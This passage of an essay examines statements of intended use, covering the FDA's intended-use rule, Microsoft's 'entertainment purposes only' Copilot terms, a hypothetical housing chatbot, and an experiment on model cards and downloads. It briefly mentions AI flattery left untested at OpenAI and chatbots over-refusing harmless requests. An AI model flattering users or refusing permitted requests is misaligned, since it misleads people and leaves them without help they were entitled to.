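The hardest question in the United States was whether a company intends every use it knows about. Doctors often use devices for purposes not on the label. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), the FDA caused an outcry in 2017 by keeping a passage that treated a company's knowledge of a use as evidence of intent. Under the version adopted in 2021, a company doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that healthcare providers use its approved device that way.

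This limit matters for honest discussion inside a company. If knowledge alone proved intent, an engineer who reported that customers were using a device for something new would create evidence against the employer. Managers would have a reason not to ask how people used the product.

The American rule also requires sellers who give a product a new purpose to supply labelling for the new use. Under eCFR's *§ 801.5 Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions may be inadequate if they omit or misstate a device's uses.

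### Copilot for entertainment and for work

The terms of use for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, include the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and warn users not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). The terms took effect in October 2025, and people noticed the sentence in April 2026. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft was heavily promoting Copilot for business.

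The contradiction is weaker than it first looks, because Microsoft uses the name for more than one product.

| | Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | An assistant for personal use, with its own website and apps | An assistant for Microsoft's office software |
| Do the consumer terms apply? | Yes | No, unless a particular app or service says so |
| Microsoft's description | "your personal AI companion" in the terms | Satya Nadella, the chief executive, praised it on an earnings call in January 2026 |

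Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'* contrasts the disclaimer with Nadella's praise, but Nadella was talking about the office product. Microsoft could sell one assistant for work and offer another for fun without contradicting itself. Customers may not notice the difference, though, since both are called Copilot.

The consumer terms contain a better example of a contradiction. They describe Copilot as entertainment, but they also cover shopping through Copilot and tasks it carries out for the user, and they make the user solely responsible for the results of those tasks.

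ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot was a search companion in Bing. The spokesperson said the phrase no longer reflected how people used the product and that Microsoft would change it in the next update. The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft stated in a note accompanying the October terms that it had rewritten and reorganised them to be clearer. It either kept the line or overlooked it while adding sections on shopping and tasks.

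On the four questions, this case offers evidence only of a conflict between statements. Nobody has reported an argument at Microsoft over whether Copilot was for entertainment, and no known failure resulted from the wording. An old sentence that nobody deleted is enough to explain the conflict. The lawyers may also have meant the line only to limit Microsoft's liability. In that case it was never a description that builders could use, and an engineer would struggle to derive a test from "entertainment purposes only."

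### When writing it down forces a decision

A statement forces a team to agree only if it rules out something that somebody wants. Compare two statements the housing department might write, and how each side would apply them to the ten questions about eviction notices in its tests:

| Statement | Product lead | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps residents with housing questions. Not a substitute for legal advice." | Answer all ten, with a warning | Refuse all ten |
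| "Explains how eviction notices work and where to get help. Never says whether a particular notice is valid." | Explain the process in all ten, give no verdict | The same |

Both sides would readily sign the first statement, but they could sign the second only if the product lead gave up verdicts and the lawyers accepted some explanation. The two sides may need an afternoon to reach that agreement, and if they fail, the head of the department learns that there is a decision to make.

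The department can check a draft before anyone signs it. Using the statement, each side separately writes down what the chatbot should do for each of the ten questions, and then they compare answers. If they differ on eight of the ten, the wording has hidden the disagreement. A reader who saw only the finished first statement would find nothing wrong with it, and neither would an audit that looked only for missing entries.

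It also matters who writes the statement. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to describe a model's purpose, users and excluded uses. This could save time on facts such as input formats. But a team has to decide the purpose of an unfinished product, and a language model can write a fluent answer before the team has done so. Colleagues who approve the text because it reads well may never find out that they disagree.

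Automation suits other fields better, such as environmental impact, because a program can measure emissions. Liang and colleagues found that software had apparently written 84.8% of the environmental impact sections, and they welcomed this because it made developers more aware of their emissions.

Legal duties may make statements of intended use less helpful. Broad wording can bring a system into the EU's high-risk category, so lawyers have a reason to add exclusions, and they can add them without consulting the people who build the product. The Commission's draft discourages this by giving little weight to exclusions that the marketing contradicts, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the prompt and filters are consistent with the exclusions.

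A statement of intended use does little for users if it has no effect on the product. In 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no launch test for it. The housing department would need to turn "never says whether a particular notice is valid" into a line of the prompt and a set of test questions, and to remove the product team's old filter. It would also need a rule about when to revisit the statement. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model, and Mitchell and colleagues had called for a new card with each release. One of their sample cards covers a toxicity model developed by the company Jigsaw, which shows why new cards are needed. The model's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay", and a later version did much better.

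A statement of intended use can also be too precise. A team that tries to list every permitted use before building anything will probably get some wrong, and people who build agents often learn what they want by watching early versions fail. A short statement with two or three firm exclusions and a review date would leave room for that learning.

### Better statements and fewer failures

The audits measured how complete developers' documentation was, but none compared the failure rates of well-documented and poorly documented models. Liang and colleagues came closer to testing an effect of model cards, but they measured downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared these models' weekly downloads for three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

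In the second of two batches, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the first batch, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups, possibly because the period included Thanksgiving. A good card may therefore attract users, but that doesn't mean the model fails less often. More people could even be using it for something it does badly.

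The experiment also couldn't show whether writing a card makes builders agree. The employee spent about 40 minutes on each card, after the models were finished. Any discussion that might have exposed a disagreement would have had to happen earlier, among the models' builders.

Comparing models with good and bad cards wouldn't show whether the cards reduce failures either. A careful team is likely to write a better card and test its model more thoroughly, so its model might fail less often even if the card had no effect.

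A fairer test would assign teams at random while they are still planning a product. Half would write their statement in the usual way. In the other half, the product, legal and engineering staff would each apply the draft to the same set of difficult requests, and the team would revise it until their answers matched. Researchers would then count the failures after release involving those kinds of request. They would also have to count the harmless requests each product refused, because a team can easily prevent bad answers by declaring almost everything out of scope.
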